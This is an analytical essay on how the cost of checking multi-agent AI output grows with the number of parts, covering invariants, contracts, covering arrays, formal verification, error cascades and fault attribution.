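A firm can't detect shared mistakes by counting votes, because the votes agree. It has to compare the majority's answers with answers it already knows to be right. By the sampling formula, showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.05/*k* takes about 60*k* correct answers in a row, where *k* is the number of parts in the task. That is about 6,000 for a task with 100 parts and about 60 million for the million-step puzzle, many more than the votes MAKER used to solve it. The firm can reuse this evidence for later tasks of the same kind, but the amount it needs still grows in proportion to *k*.

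Sometimes the firm can look directly for the cause of a shared mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a project that published counts from a satellite catalogue after two programs had agreed on them. The programs used different languages and data structures, but three of the seven counts were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. Both programs had imported the same list of status codes, and whoever compiled it had misread the catalogue's definitions. The first correction got two more codes wrong, and the new checks missed that too. A line-by-line reading of the original definitions finally revealed the error.

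In the heat pump report, every agent might read a column of installed pumps as annual sales. Ten votes per chapter would then confirm the wrong figure in every chapter that uses the column. A person who reads the statistical office's definition can catch the mistake for all those chapters at once. This part of the checking therefore grows with the number of definitions, which may be much smaller than the number of chapters.

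## Must every pair of parts be checked against each other?

Voting can make each module of the accounting system more reliable, but it doesn't help when modules that are each correct on their own produce errors when combined. Suppose a customer buys goods for $100 plus $20 in sales tax. The invoicing module debits the customer's account by $120 and credits $120 to sales. The tax module then credits $20 to the tax account, because the agent that wrote it assumed invoicing would credit only $100 to sales. Each module passes its own tests, but the ledger now has $120 in debits and $140 in credits.

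A reviewer could look for such conflicts by comparing every pair of modules, which takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons for *k* modules. At 15 minutes per comparison, the 2,016 pairs among 64 modules would take 504 hours, and the 8,128 pairs among 128 modules would take 2,032 hours. The term *d·q·k²* in Klein and Wieczorek's model describes this work. But a reviewer would find the extra $20 just by adding up the ledger, without comparing any modules.

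### One sum for the whole ledger

The rule that total debits equal total credits is an invariant, a condition that must hold whatever the individual modules do. Checking it takes one pass over the entries, regardless of which module wrote them. If each module writes 1,000 entries a month, a program adds up 64,000 numbers for 64 modules and 128,000 for 128. The work grows linearly with *k*, and either sum takes a fraction of a second.

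Some other requirements concern every pair but take little work to check. If all 64 chapters of the heat pump report must use the same base year, an editor can compare each chapter with one reference year, because chapters that match it also match each other. If no two invoices may share a number, a program can sort the numbers, which puts any duplicates side by side. Sorting *k* numbers takes on the order of *k* log *k* steps, which grows slightly faster than linearly.

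Contradictions in prose are harder to find. The chapter on Poland might say that Polish factories sell most of their heat pumps to Germany, while the chapter on Germany says Germany imports hardly any. An editor could group the claims by subject and compare only those within a group, but would then miss contradictions between groups.

An invariant also detects only the errors that break it. If the invoicing module leaves the sales tax out of both sides of an entry, debits still equal credits, so the company needs a second invariant, such as requiring the tax account to match the tax due on the original invoices. It will probably want others, such as requiring unpaid invoices to add up to what customers owe. Each takes one more pass, so the total work stays linear if the number of invariants doesn't grow with *k*. If every new module needed its own reconciliation with each existing one, the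 work would be quadratic again.

An exact check has to read every entry, so the work grows at least linearly with the number of entries. A check of the final state may also come too late. The books can balance on the last day of the month even though the company paid a supplier twice on the tenth.

### Checking each module against a contract

The agents could have avoided the $20 error by agreeing in advance on what each module posts. A written contract might state that all amounts sent to the ledger are in dollars, that credits to sales exclude tax, and that only the tax module posts to the tax account. A reviewer who checks the invoicing module against this contract finds the mistake without opening the tax module. With 64 modules, reviewers make 64 such checks instead of comparing all 2,016 pairs of modules.

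The contract must state what a module may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The reviewer can usually skip checking modules in pairs if every module keeps its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, and other modules guarantee everything it assumes. One exception is when guarantees depend on each other in a circle. If the invoicing module posts a sale only after the tax module has posted the tax, and the tax module waits for the sale, both can keep their contracts without ever posting anything.

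When modules are checked against a contract, the number of checks grows linearly with the number of modules only if each module has a limited number of clauses to follow. If every module adds a clause that every module must follow, 64 modules have 64 clauses each, which makes 4,096 checks. The contract also has to stay fixed. If the agents add modules one at a time and each addition changes a clause that all existing modules use, someone has to recheck every module after each addition. Going from one module to 64 then takes 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 checks, more than the number of pairs.

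The contract also has to cover every way one module can affect another, and the people who write it may not think of them all. Suppose an invoice has three lines of $1.02 each, and the tax rate is 20 percent. A module that rounds the tax on each line gets 20 cents three times, or $0.60. A module that calculates the tax on the total of $3.06 gets $0.61. Both follow a contract that requires amounts in whole cents. People will probably add a clause about rounding only after someone has had to track down the one-cent difference.

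### Ten test runs for 7,875 pairs

Some conflicts appear only with particular settings. The invoicing module might record foreign sales in dollars or in the customer's currency, and the purchasing module might value stock at its latest price or its average price. That makes four combinations, and perhaps only one of them causes an error. With 126 modules that have two settings each, there are 7,875 pairs, so testing all four combinations for every pair separately would take 31,500 tests.

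A single run of the whole system tests one combination of settings for every pair of components. Software testers use this to build covering arrays, which are tables that list the settings for each run so that the runs together test every combination for every pair. For 126 components with two settings each, ten runs are enough.

The reason lies in how the two settings, A and B, are assigned. In the first run, every module has setting A. Over the other nine, each module has setting B exactly five times, and no two modules have it in the same five runs. There are 126 ways to choose five runs out of nine, one for each module. The first run tests every pair of modules with both set to A. Any two modules also have B together at least once, because two sets of five runs out of nine must overlap. Since the two sets are the same size but differ, the first module has B without the second in at least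 one run, and the second has B without the first in another.

In general, *N* runs cover as many components as there are ways to choose half of *N*, rounded up, from *N* − 1.

| Runs | Two-valued components covered | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 45 |
| 8 | 35 | 595 |
| 10 | 126 | 7,875 |
| 12 | 462 | 106,491 |
| 20 | 92,378 | about 4.3 billion |

The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of components, and no other choice of settings needs fewer runs. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011) recount in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* that several mathematicians proved this independently around 1970. Alfréd Rényi's book contains a proof for even numbers of runs. Katona (1973) proved the harder case of odd numbers in *Two applications (for search theory and truth functions) of Sperner type theorems*. Kleitman and Spencer published the result the same year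 in *Families of k-independent sets*.

Components with more settings need more runs. Two components with four settings each have 16 combinations, so checking them all takes at least 16 runs. Francetić and Stevens (2015), in *Asymptotic size of covering arrays*, explain that the number of runs still grows logarithmically with the number of components. With four settings per component, doubling the number of components eventually adds about two runs on average, compared with one run for two settings. They also point out that arrays of the ideal size are hard to construct when components have more than two settings.

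The total cost usually grows faster than the number of runs, because a run with more modules tends to take longer. If the cost of a run is proportional to *k*, the total grows as *k* log *k*, slightly faster than linearly. Each run also has to be judged a success or a failure. A machine can do this if the ledger's totals are enough to decide, but if an accountant needs a day for each result, ten runs take ten days.

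Covering arrays could also help a firm choose a team. With two candidate agents for each of ten roles, there are 1,024 possible teams, but six trial runs are enough to try each candidate alongside every candidate for the other roles. With twenty candidates for each role, the firm would need at least 400 runs, far fewer than the ten trillion possible teams.

### What the ten runs miss

A fault may need three settings at once, such as a refund to a tax-exempt customer in a foreign currency. Covering arrays can handle larger combinations, but the number of runs rises quickly. For ten components with two settings each, Lawrence and colleagues give these figures:

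| Settings that have to interact | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 96 to 116 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

For any fixed size of combination, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of *k*, but it grows faster for larger combinations. Each doubling of *k* adds about one run on average for pairs, between 3.2 and 7.6 for triples, and between 29 and 220 for combinations of six. The figures for triples and sixes are ranges because nobody knows the exact minimum number of runs. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most software errors involve only a few parameters. That evidence is about conventional programs, and agents that read each other's text may interact in ways that no list of settings describes.

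A covering array also doesn't account for what happened before each run. If each run starts with an empty ledger, ten successful runs don't reveal an error that appears only after 10,000 entries, or only when payroll runs before purchasing. Testing every order of modules isn't practical, since even ten modules can run in 3,628,800 orders.

The guarantee also assumes that the same settings always produce the same result, which isn't true of most agents. Suppose two agents conflict in 20 percent of the runs where a certain combination occurs. If the array includes that combination once, the test misses the conflict 80 percent of the time. Repeating all ten runs 14 times, for a total of 140 runs, would raise the chance of finding it to about 96 percent, if the repetitions are independent. A rarer conflict would need more runs. The number of repetitions depends on how often the conflict occurs,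 not directly on *k*, so this needn't change the growth rate. But a firm that wants to find every such conflict needs more repetitions as the number of possible conflicts rises.

### When every joint behavior has to be safe

Suppose the company has $1,000 in its bank account. The purchasing agent checks the balance and sees enough money to pay a supplier $800. Before it pays, the payroll agent sees the same balance and prepares to pay $800 in wages. Each agent follows its rules, but together they overdraw the account. If either had paid before the other checked the balance, the other would have seen only $200 and stopped. A thousand test runs might never produce the bad timing, so a company that can't tolerate an overdraft has to consider every way the agents' actions can overlap.

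The number of possible situations multiplies with each added agent. If an agent can be in ten states, such as idle, checking the balance, waiting for approval or paying, two agents have 100 joint states, because each state of one can occur with each state of the other. Three agents have 1,000, and *k* agents have 10^*k*. A program that examined a billion states a second would need ten seconds for ten agents, but about 3,200 years for twenty. In practice, the agents can't reach all these states, and good tools skip many that are equivalent to ones already checked. This lets a tool handle more agents, but the number of states it must check often still grows exponentially.

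*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) compares how the computation required by several formal methods grows with the length of a plan and the number of agents. "Polynomial" in the table means the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. The model describes all the states a system can reach.

| Method | As the plan gets longer | As agents are added | Reported limit |
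|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each action against rules before it runs (AgentSpec) | Constant per action | Not tested with more than one agent | Milliseconds per rule |
| Checking one agent's plan against a rule about the order of events | Proportional to the size of the model, exponential in the length of the rule | Doesn't apply | 5 to 30 actions |
| Checking what several agents can do together | Polynomial in the size of the model | PSPACE-complete | Not evaluated |
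| Checking what a group of agents can force to happen, if each knows the others' state | Polynomial in the size of the model and the rule | Polynomial | Not evaluated |
| The same, if agents can't see each other's state | Undecidable | Undecidable | Doesn't apply |
| Checking a fixed workflow diagram (AgentProof) | Proportional to the size of the diagram times the size of the rule | Single-agent workflows only | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
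| Estimating risk from a statistical model of earlier runs (ProbGuard) | Polynomial in the number of states | Not tested with more than one agent | Two fields of use |

A computer can solve a "PSPACE-complete" problem with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. "Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider the undecidable case the realistic one, because agents based on language models don't see each other's internal reasoning. The undecidability result assumes that agents can remember everything that has happened, however long they run. A company can still get an answer if it limits the agents' memory or the number of steps, although the answer may take a very long time to compute.

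The "polynomial" entry for added agents means that the computation required is polynomial in the size of a model that includes all the agents, not in the number of agents. If each agent has ten states, a model of *k* agents can have 10^*k* states, so even computation proportional to the model's size can grow exponentially with *k*.

The column for added agents comes almost entirely from theory. The survey covers two studies that verify systems of several agents, and both combine the agents into a single machine before checking it. There are therefore no measurements of how the work of checking grows from, say, four agents to eight. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between agents as one direction for research on this problem.

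It's often easier to prevent the bad joint states than to search for them. The bank account could process one payment at a time and refuse any that would overdraw it. The company then has to verify only that rule and the program that enforces it, whatever the agents do. Each payment needs one check, so the amount of checking grows with the number of payments. This works when every dangerous action has to pass through one place. It wouldn't stop two sales agents from promising the last heat pump in stock to different customers by email.

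### Who talks to whom

Companies can also reduce the number of links between agents. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organization in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. They compare two layouts, assuming that each communication channel takes a fraction *c* of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, each of the *k* agents has *k* − 1 channels, so the share of time spent coordinating is

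*c*(*k* − 1)

A reporting tree, in which every agent except the top one reports to a single superior, has only *k* − 1 channels in total. Each takes up the time of two agents, so the average share is

2*c*(*k* − 1)/*k*

If *c* is 1 percent, 64 fully connected agents would spend 63 percent of their time coordinating, while the same agents in a tree would spend about 2 percent. Multiplying by *k* gives the group's total, which grows quadratically when everyone is connected, as *ck*(*k* − 1), and linearly in a tree, as 2*c*(*k* − 1).

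One manager can be overloaded even when the average load is low. If all 63 other agents report to one agent, that agent spends 63 percent of its time on them. Adding middle managers spreads the load, but information then passes through more summaries. If the invoicing team reports only that sales entries work, the manager above both teams won't know that those entries include tax. A tree therefore reduces the time agents spend talking, but their modules still depend on each other.

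In Zarov and colleagues' longer software and betting tasks, coordination took 12 percent of working time when the chief executive could hire one specialist and 30 percent when it could hire up to eight. The tree formula explained most of the variation between team sizes (R² = 0.88), while the fully connected formula fit the data worse than simply using the average (R² = −0.43). This comparison depends partly on counting use of the shared archive as coordination. The chief executive also chose how many agents to hire, so harder tasks may have led to both larger teams and more coordination.

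Zarov and colleagues describe this growth as sublinear, which is true of the share of each agent's time spent coordinating. But the total time spent coordinating grew faster than the number of agents. Two agents who each spend 12.2 percent of their time coordinating together use about a quarter of one agent's time. Nine agents at 29.1 percent use 2.6 agents' time, which is nearly 11 times as much for 4.5 times as many agents. The tree formula predicts that the total will become roughly proportional to *k* in larger groups, but nine agents are too few to test that.

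The organizations weren't really trees either. In the larger teams, specialists came to spend about 12 percent of their time on each other and at most about 3 percent on the chief executive. Each specialist gained about a third of a contact for every extra teammate, compared with one in a fully connected group. If that rate held in even larger teams, the total number of contacts would still grow quadratically, but with a smaller constant. The number of pairs who exchanged direct messages grew more slowly, almost exactly in proportion to the number of specialists. These figures measure coordination while the agents work, not how long it takes to check what they produce.

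### Keeping the cost of coupling linear

The time needed to check coupling grows linearly with *k* if a fixed number of invariants covers the whole result, each module has a limited number of contract clauses to follow, and the number of pairs that still need a direct comparison grows no faster than *k*. Suppose a reviewer of the accounting system spends ten minutes on each of six clauses per module, and one pair for every four modules needs a 15-minute comparison. With 64 modules, the clauses take 64 hours and the pairs take four, while comparing every pair would take 504 hours. With 128 modules, the total is 136 hours, while comparing every pair would take 2,032.

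This is a large saving, but Klein and Wieczorek's theory needs the checking time per agent to fall towards zero, and here it stays at a little over an hour per module. If a program could check the clauses, the reviewer would spend only four hours on 64 modules and eight on 128, which is still linear growth. The reviewer's time would grow sublinearly only if the share of modules that need a direct comparison kept falling as the system grew.

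## Do errors spread or die out as agents pass work on?

An agent's output can meet every term of its contract and still contain a wrong figure. Suppose the heat pump report now begins with an agent that looks up the average price of a heat pump. It finds the price without installation, which is about a third of what customers pay. Sixty-four country agents multiply this price by the number of pumps sold, so every market in the report comes out at about a third of its true size. The country agents did their own work correctly, but the first agent's mistake spread to all of their results, which researchers call a cascade.

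An error can also die out. If the Polish statistical office publishes a much higher price, the agent writing that chapter might notice the difference and correct it. The damage from one mistake, and the amount of checking it calls for, depend on how often agents catch such errors and how many others read their work.

### The chance of taking over an error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a formula for the chance that an agent takes over an error. Call the agents whose output it reads its neighbors, and let β be the chance that it accepts a false claim from one neighbor. It then resists that neighbor with probability 1 − β. If *m* neighbors make the same false claim and the agent resists each of them independently, it resists them all with probability (1 − β)^*m*. The chance that it takes over the error is therefore

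1 − (1 − β)^*m*

The full version multiplies β by *s*, the probability that a given neighbor has the error, and takes the product of 1 − β*s* over all neighbors. When every neighbor has the error, the results are:

| β | One neighbor | Three neighbors | Six neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 37% | 37% | 75% | 94% |

The last row uses the value Xie and colleagues estimated for teams in which every agent reads every other.

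In this formula, an agent is more likely to adopt a wrong price from six neighbors than from one, even if all six copied it from the same place. Neighbors with the right price make no difference, although in practice two conflicting prices might prompt an agent to look the figure up. A separate constant, δ, covers all the ways an agent can drop an error from one round to the next.

Early on, an error grows if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a team of *k* agents who all read each other, ρ is *k* − 1. If δ is 2.5 percent, as estimated for such teams, an error grows among six agents when β is above 0.5 percent, and among 64 when β is above 0.04 percent. The test is less useful for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero, because it predicts no growth even though an error can still travel from one end to the other.

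In a chain where each agent works once and reads only the previous agent's work, a mistake by the first agent reaches the second with probability β and the third with probability β². The expected number of agents with the error is then 1 + β + β² + …, which never exceeds 1/(1 − β). With β at 50 percent, it stays below two, however long the chain is. If all the other agents read the first agent's work directly, the expected number in a team of *k* agents is 1 + β(*k* − 1), or 32.5 in a team of 64 with the same β.

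Larger teams also make more original mistakes. If each agent has the same small chance of making one, the number of faulty outputs grows roughly in proportion to *k* in a long chain. When every agent reads every other agent's output, the number grows roughly with the square of *k*, until different errors start to reach the same agents.

### One outdated notice

Xie and colleagues imitated an accidental error by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. They tested six common software frameworks for building agent teams, two for chains, two for stars (in which a central agent deals with all the others) and two for teams in which every agent reads every other agent's output.

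In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and some of these teams included a reviewer. In the chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the workers once the central agent accepted it. The fully connected teams were almost completely contaminated within three message steps.

In the star networks, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks. Errors that started with a worker reached only 9.7 percent of agents in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other, because they had to get past the central agent first.

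These experiments probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. The first agent had little reason to question the notice because agents normally follow their instructions, but it might have questioned the same claim in another agent's draft. The estimates of β ranged from 37 percent in the fully connected teams to 92 percent in chains, so a company can't assume that a β measured in one layout holds in another.

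Xie and colleagues also measured the effect of correcting an error late. On average, one round of work was contaminated when they intervened at step 2, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Some of this increase is expected, because a later correction leaves more rounds in which agents can repeat the error, but it still means there is more work to redo.

### Chains in which errors shrink

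Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite pattern. They had chains of agents write and revise answers about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers. They split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a judging model to score each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims the evidence supported less well.

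In 250 runs with two agents, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345. In 250 runs with three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6 percent became more accurate or more cautious and 7.3 percent got worse.

But another 15.2 percent of claims disappeared or lost correct content. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains, so some of the improvement came from saying less. A single agent that could look things up in documents was more accurate, at 0.798, but also scored higher for unsupported claims, at 0.333.

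The models also appear to have worked in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's average score matches the average for the third position to six decimal places. The score may have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims rather than because a third agent revised the answer. The study's design includes chains of five and seven agents to test whether errors level off or return, but the figures above come from chains of two and three.

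The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model knows enough about photosynthesis to recognize a false claim about it, but it can't use general knowledge to check whether a company has moved a data source. An error probably dies out more easily when the next agent has its own evidence. A wrong heat pump price is more like the outdated notice, unless the country agents look up prices themselves.

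### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

A company could estimate how far errors will spread by testing how each agent responds to them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPA, which runs the same task with and without a planted error. A separate model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. REPA uses these differences to estimate how much of an error gets into an agent's input and how much of that reaches its output.

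REPA then traces the error through the workflow. In a simplified case, if a country agent passes on 80 percent of an error and the summary agent passes on half of what it receives, 40 percent reaches the summary. If another route carries 30 percent, REPA adds the two and predicts 70 percent. The actual method does this calculation separately for several kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevant content.

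Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six ways of organizing the agents. Their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, has 1,500 questions from ten subjects and datasets. REPA's predicted ranking of how strongly errors affected the output had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the effect directly. REPA predicts how much the final text changes, which isn't the same as the chance of a wrong answer.

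The method can also suggest which agent needs help. When the researchers gave extra documents to the agent they had identified with REPA, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and the system used 16 percent more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). They compared this with giving no extra documents, so much of the gain may have come from the documents rather than from the choice of agent. The estimates also apply to only one workflow, so a company that changes its workflow's layout will probably need to measure again.

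### What a factor of 17.2 measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They report that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, rather than failure rates.

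In the table, the last column divides each layout's failure rate by that of a single agent, using the average success rates.

| Layout | Amplification factor | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents who debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
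| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. It couldn't be near 17.2, because a single agent already failed 53.4 percent of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 figure next to a theorem that the ratio for independent agents can't exceed the number of agents. The main experiments used teams of up to four.

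The independent agents didn't pass errors to each other either. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so every mistake went straight into the result. Layouts in which agents or a coordinator compared answers had 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents had 4.6 percent more. This supports comparing outputs, although doing so didn't lead to more completed tasks on average. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor had no statistically significant direct relation to performance.

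The kind of task mattered much more. With a central coordinator, performance rose by 80.8 percent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, but fell by 50.3 percent on a planning task where each step depended on the last.

### More agents, more tokens

Passing work on can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, looked at 371 math problems for which they could identify the first agent's answer in a workflow called ChatEval. By the end, 36 right answers had become wrong and only six wrong ones had become right. In one case, the right answer was still in the agents' messages but not in the final output.

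One study compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout and running each workflow three times. The single agent was right 76.7 percent of the time. Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, did better overall. It was right 79.7 percent of the time and used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. ChatEval used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent and was right 74.9 percent of the time. Three other workflows used between a third and a half of the single agent's tokens, but their accuracy was seven to nine percentage points lower.

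The ranking was different on another benchmark, GAIA, which requires web research and work with files. A workflow called Jarvis solved 46.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 37.6 percent for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. These results come from one run of 165 tasks. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer models may gain more or less from working in teams.

### One early check or many late corrections

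A person could check the heat pump price before the 64 country agents use it. Suppose this takes ten minutes, the price has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and the check catches 80 percent of errors. If the price is wrong, correcting each chapter later takes 15 minutes. The early check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 15, or 0.24 minutes, per chapter. That comes to 2.4 minutes for ten chapters and 15.4 minutes for 64, so on average the check saves more time than it takes only if there are at least 42 chapters.

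More generally, let *p* be the chance of an error, *d* the chance that the check catches it, *m* the number of parts the error would contaminate and *r* the cost of repairing each. An early check is worthwhile if it costs less than

*p·d·m·r*

The value of the check grows with the number of agents that rely on the result, while its cost stays the same.

A reviewer who waits for the finished report may find 64 wrong market sizes that all come from one mistake. The reviewer first has to work out that they share a cause, which can be difficult. Then agents have to recalculate all 64 figures, and someone has to check them again.

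On the other hand, an error that reaches every chapter is easy to detect, because a reviewer who compares any one chapter with its original sources will find the wrong price. If the error had died out after two chapters, a reviewer who checked one chapter at random would miss it 97 percent of the time. Comparing chapters with each other doesn't reveal an error that reached all of them, since they all use the same price.

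Early checks keep a few shared mistakes from requiring many repairs. But someone still has to check each country's own sales figures, so total checking can grow linearly with the number of chapters.

### Where Sherlock puts its checks

Checking every agent's output before another agent uses it could stop most cascades, but checks by language models can be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a single check could cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing the output. Their system, from Microsoft and the University of Texas, therefore checks only the agents whose mistakes are most likely to spoil the final result.

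To measure how much an agent mattered, the researchers ran a workflow normally, then introduced a fault at that agent, reran everything after it, and recorded how far final accuracy fell. In a little over half of cases, the fault was a wrong output. In the others, they changed the agent's instructions or removed information it should have received. They used more than 100 workflows and recorded over 15,000 runs.

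Faults at the last agent did the most damage, because no later agent could correct them. Faults at the first agent did the next most, because all later work depends on how it understands the task. Faults at the agents in between did less damage, although they did more when the agent combined work from many others. Sherlock therefore checks the last agent, then the first, and then the middle agents with the most inputs, until its budget runs out.

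Ro and colleagues found that the number of agents that read an output had little or no effect on the damage from an error in it. But they measured the accuracy of one final answer, and later agents could often correct errors from the middle of the workflow. In the heat pump example, 64 agents use a wrong price and every chapter of the report is part of the result, so the number of readers affects how many chapters need repair. A company would have to choose where to check based on which kind of damage it cares about.

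Sherlock also uses a small trained model to pick a type of check for each agent, such as asking a larger model to criticize the output or taking the majority of several answers. The choice is based on the likely gain in accuracy and the cost.

While a check is running, Sherlock lets the next agents start work as if the output were right, but only as far as they can get before the check ends. If a check takes 60 seconds and each agent takes 25, two agents can finish in that time. If the check then changes the output substantially, Sherlock discards the work that depended on it and restarts from the corrected version. The expected waste is the chance of such a change times the cost of the discarded work, so a 30 percent chance of discarding $2 of work gives an expected waste of 60 cents.

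Sherlock determines whether a change is substantial by measuring how much the wording of the two versions overlaps. This was no better than guessing for code and math, so Sherlock redoes all the dependent work on those tasks. Redoing work is fine for a draft chapter, but it can't unsend an email or recover a payment, so agents that take such actions would have to wait for the check first.

Sherlock's reported gains come from three different comparisons. Accuracy was 18.3 percent higher on average than without any checks. Running ahead instead of waiting for each check cut the average time to a checked result by 48.7 percent on programming tasks and by 21.9 and 30.6 percent on the other two benchmarks. Checking cost 26.0 percent less than with AFlow, a system that searches for good workflows by trial and error, but still more than not checking.

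The agents used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while one type of check used a model almost nine times as large. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from a better model redoing the work. Checking would also improve accuracy less if the agents made fewer mistakes.

### From nine agents to ten thousand

Kim and colleagues used up to four agents in their main experiments and up to nine in a smaller one. Jamshidi and colleagues planned for at most seven. The other studies mainly compare layouts or workflows and don't track how errors spread as a team grows into the hundreds.

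Some actual projects are far larger. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at most about 5 percent of the pairs communicated directly. A short chain, or a small team in which everyone reads everyone, is not a good guide to such a project.

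Even when agents work in a simple chain, tests on a short chain can't settle how far errors would spread in a long one. In a chain of three agents, an error by the first would reach the last in about 47 out of 50 runs if β is 97 percent and 49 if β is 99 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In a chain of 200, the error would reach 33 agents on average if β is 97 percent and 87 if it is 99 percent.

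β could also change as teams grow. An agent with 200 messages to read may overlook a false claim in one of them, or it may see the claim so often that it stops doubting it. The agents' own workload is just as uncertain. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula in which the number of reasoning turns grows with roughly the 1.7th power of team size. For 200 agents, it gives about 25,000 turns, compared with an average of seven for a single agent, but they fitted it to small teams, and a different layout could change the result completely.

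## What does it cost to find which agent caused a failure?

Adding up the ledger shows that the accounting system's debits and credits differ by $20, but it doesn't show whether the invoicing module or the tax module caused the error. Finding the cause is called attribution, and a company can often do without it.

Suppose a company's agents produce a short report for $20 of computing, and one report in ten fails its final test. The company can discard the failures and start again, so it needs about 1.1 attempts per good report. Paying an analyst to spend half an hour finding the cause of a failure would probably cost more than another attempt.

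Redoing the whole task after each failure takes much more work as the number of parts grows. If each of *k* parts is right 99 percent of the time and one wrong part ruins the whole, the company needs 1/0.99^*k* attempts on average. That is 2.7 attempts with 100 parts and 152 with 500, and the 152 attempts add up to about 76,000 pieces of work. If the company knew which parts were wrong, it could redo only those, and 500 parts would take about 505 pieces of work. The local checks on country chapters identify the wrong parts, but those on coupled modules may not.

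Starting again also doesn't help when the same fault returns every time, so the company has to find the faulty part and repair it. It may also need to know who was responsible, to decide which provider to pay or to settle liability for the damage.

### Paying for a joint result

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two workers who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight they load doesn't show how much each of them contributed. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this is one reason firms exist. Someone has to watch the workers, and that person has a reason to do it well if they keep whatever is left after paying everyone else.

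A buyer who hires 64 agent providers to build one ledger has the same difficulty. The buyer can easily see whether the ledger balances, but has to inspect the work to learn which provider deserves less money. Klein and Wieczorek's market of specialists would have this measurement cost.

Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if a team divides its whole output among its members and nobody can observe individual effort, no way of dividing it gives everyone a full incentive to work. Suppose a provider can spend $1 on an extra test that saves the team $10. If four providers share the savings equally, the provider gets $2.50 and runs the test, but if 64 share them, it gets about 16 cents and skips the test.

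One of Holmström's remedies is to fine the whole team whenever the result falls short and give the money to someone outside the team. This requires detecting the failure but not finding who caused it. But if 64 providers each make a mistake in 1 percent of tasks, 47 percent of tasks fail, and even a careful provider pays the fine almost half the time. Providers would presumably charge for that risk or insist on attribution.

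### Finding the fault by rerunning

Finding the source of a fault can take very few runs when the fault is reproducible. Suppose the company has an old accounting system that works and replaces its 64 modules one at a time. The complete new system fails. A tester runs it with the first 32 modules new and the last 32 old. If that fails, the fault is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. By halving the remaining range with each run, the tester finds the faulty module in six runs. With 128 modules it takes seven, since the number of runs is the base-2 logarithm of the number of modules.

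Finding a conflict between two modules takes about twice as many runs as finding a single faulty module. The tester takes the new modules in a fixed order and finds the smallest number that makes the system fail. The last of these must be one of the pair, because the system worked without it. The tester keeps that module in place and searches for its partner in the same way. This takes about 12 runs for 64 modules. A covering array can detect such a conflict in ten runs, so also finding the pair roughly doubles the total.

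Both searches assume that adding new modules never hides the failure. Delta debugging, a method that Andreas Zeller developed for software, makes weaker assumptions. It splits the suspect parts into groups, then tests each group alone and all the parts except that group. If one of these smaller sets still fails, it repeats the process on that set; otherwise it splits the parts into smaller groups. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of *k* in easy cases and with the square of *k* in the worst ones.

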